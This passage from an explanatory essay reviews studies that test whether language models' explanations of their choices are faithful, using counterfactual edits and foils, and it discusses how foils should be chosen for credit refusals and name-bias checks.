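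One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its explanation for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile, giving 2010 as the year the director died. The sentence didn't have to be true because the explanation had cited only missing information. When Rastogi asked the question again in a fresh prompt, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*.

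Any added sentence might have drawn the model's attention to that film, so there were two controls. One added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, from an article on Chilean football. The other put each of the two sentences in the profile of a third film that the model hadn't mentioned. None of these additions changed the model's choice. The model also gave its original answer when the prompt was rerun unchanged.

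Rastogi repeated the procedure in three experiments with six small open models. The table shows the number of cases in which the model chose the edited option with one sentence but not with the other. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| Experiment | Edited option | Chosen only with the named fact | Chosen only with the irrelevant sentence | p |
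|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | Rejected | 25 | 7 | 0.021 |
| Three models, four options | Unmentioned | 17 | 6 | 0.243 |
| Three other models, four options | Rejected | 10 | 6 | 1.000 |
| Three other models, four options | Unmentioned | 13 | 4 | 0.245 |
| First three models, six options | Rejected | 32 | 15 | 0.149 |
| First three models, six options | Unmentioned | 22 | 5 | 0.017 |

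The named fact won more often in every row, but only two of the results are significant. The result in the last row depends on one model, Mistral 7B. The result in the first row holds whichever model we leave out, but it comes from about 380 questions, and the named fact made the difference in only about 7% of them.

The effect on probabilities was more consistent. In all six comparisons, the named fact raised the probability of the edited option more than the irrelevant sentence did, by 2 to 5 percentage points on average. Rastogi treats these figures as exploratory, and they exclude a reasoning model for which probabilities weren't available. But they suggest the missing fact often had a small influence that didn't change the answer.

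The study's strongest result came from the irrelevant sentence, not the fact the model named. In the experiment with six options, that sentence made the model choose the rejected option but not the unmentioned one in 36 cases, and the reverse in only 9. The rejected option is often the runner-up, with about twice the probability of the unmentioned one before any edit, so a smaller change in probability might be enough to make the model choose it. Rastogi could neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

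A switch therefore doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one. The sentences with the named fact also read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones. When Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in naturalness, the result in the first row was no longer significant.

When a model doesn't switch its answer, that proves even less. The loan applicant's history was a real reason for the refusal, even though 12 more points for it would not have got her approved. A rejected option may likewise lack several things, so supplying one may not be enough. The test can refute the claim that the missing fact was the only obstacle, but the models' explanations didn't include that claim.

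In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model said that a profile lacked something it actually contained. A reader can catch such errors by checking the profile, without rerunning the model.

Even counting switches was difficult. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first program for reading the answers recorded the option the model had rejected as the one it had chosen. With the uncorrected program, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

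### Edits that flip the model's own answer

A tester can also let the model propose the change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked a model to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change its answer, and then classify the edited version. If the answer changed, they counted the edit as a faithful explanation.

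The experiments used ten models and two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one text entails another. The table shows how often the edits worked, averaged over three ways of prompting the model.

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% (1B) | 89.3% (70B) |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% (1.5B) | 87.3% (72B) |
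| Entailment | Llama 3 | 19.8% (1B) | 88.5% (70B) |
| Entailment | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% (1.5B) | 93.6% (72B) |

Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. But it's hard to tell whether a model's edits reflect knowledge of what would change its own answer or just of what would change anyone's. In the paper's illustration, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the model rewrites it to say that the film was engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any competent reader would classify the new version as positive. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't test whether edits by a different model would have worked as well.

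The illustration also changes every criticism at once, so it doesn't show whether changing just one would have been enough. The researchers measured how much of the original text each edit kept, but they don't claim that the models found the smallest edit that would work.

One of the prompts asked the model to list the words responsible for its answer, then change only those. These edits tended to be smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But their success rate was often lower. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 94.0% to 82.9% on film reviews. Explanations can therefore look more sensible to people while becoming less accurate about the model.

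Even a perfect editor would leave out influences too weak to flip the answer, such as Martin's name.

### Who should choose the foil?

Both tasks in that study have only two possible answers, so the foil is always the other one. When a task has more than two, someone has to choose the foil. In Rastogi's test, the model chose it by naming the option it had ruled out. A model that picks its own foil can end up explaining why it rejected an option that few people would have considered. In the question about the two directors, for example, the foil was *The Hole in the Wall*, which was not one of the two films in the question.

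A lender has a stronger motive to choose badly. It can calculate both of the rankings that Regulation B allows and send a refused applicant whichever one is less likely to lead to a complaint. The regulator could prevent this by telling all lenders which average to use. The average for applicants who were barely approved seems the better choice, because they got the credit she wanted. The average for all applicants includes people the lender refused, so it explains why her score was low more directly than why she was refused.

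But even the marginal average can combine applicants who passed in different ways. Suppose half of the marginal approvals score 50 on income, 10 on history and 21 on credit use, and the other half score 20, 34 and 27. Together they average 35, 22 and 24, as in the table, although none of them has that profile. Our applicant falls short of the first half almost entirely on income, but she has a higher income than the second half and falls short of them mainly on history. The first comparison is more useful to her if she expects a raise next year; otherwise, she would probably rather hear about the second.

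She knows this better than the lender does, so there is good reason to let her ask for a comparison of her own as well as a standard one. The lender might object that with enough comparisons she could reconstruct its scorecard and learn how to manipulate it. That would justify limiting how many she can request. A data protection authority or court could settle disputes, as the CJEU requires for trade secrets.

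Martin, the person affected, might instead ask whether the model would have reached the same verdict about someone with another name. The foil is then a "no" on a description identical except for the name. Because the name is the only difference, no ranking of factors could exclude it, and even an explanation required to mention only the largest factor would include it. The manager would still have to decide whether three percentage points are too many, but she would be judging the name alone, without weighing it against the thank-you slide.

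Martin can ask this question only if he suspects that his name mattered. Most people who receive a plausible explanation that doesn't mention their name have no reason to suspect this. An overseer should therefore choose some foils in advance, including changes of name, and test them whether or not anyone asks. Martin couldn't do this testing himself because it takes thousands of runs.
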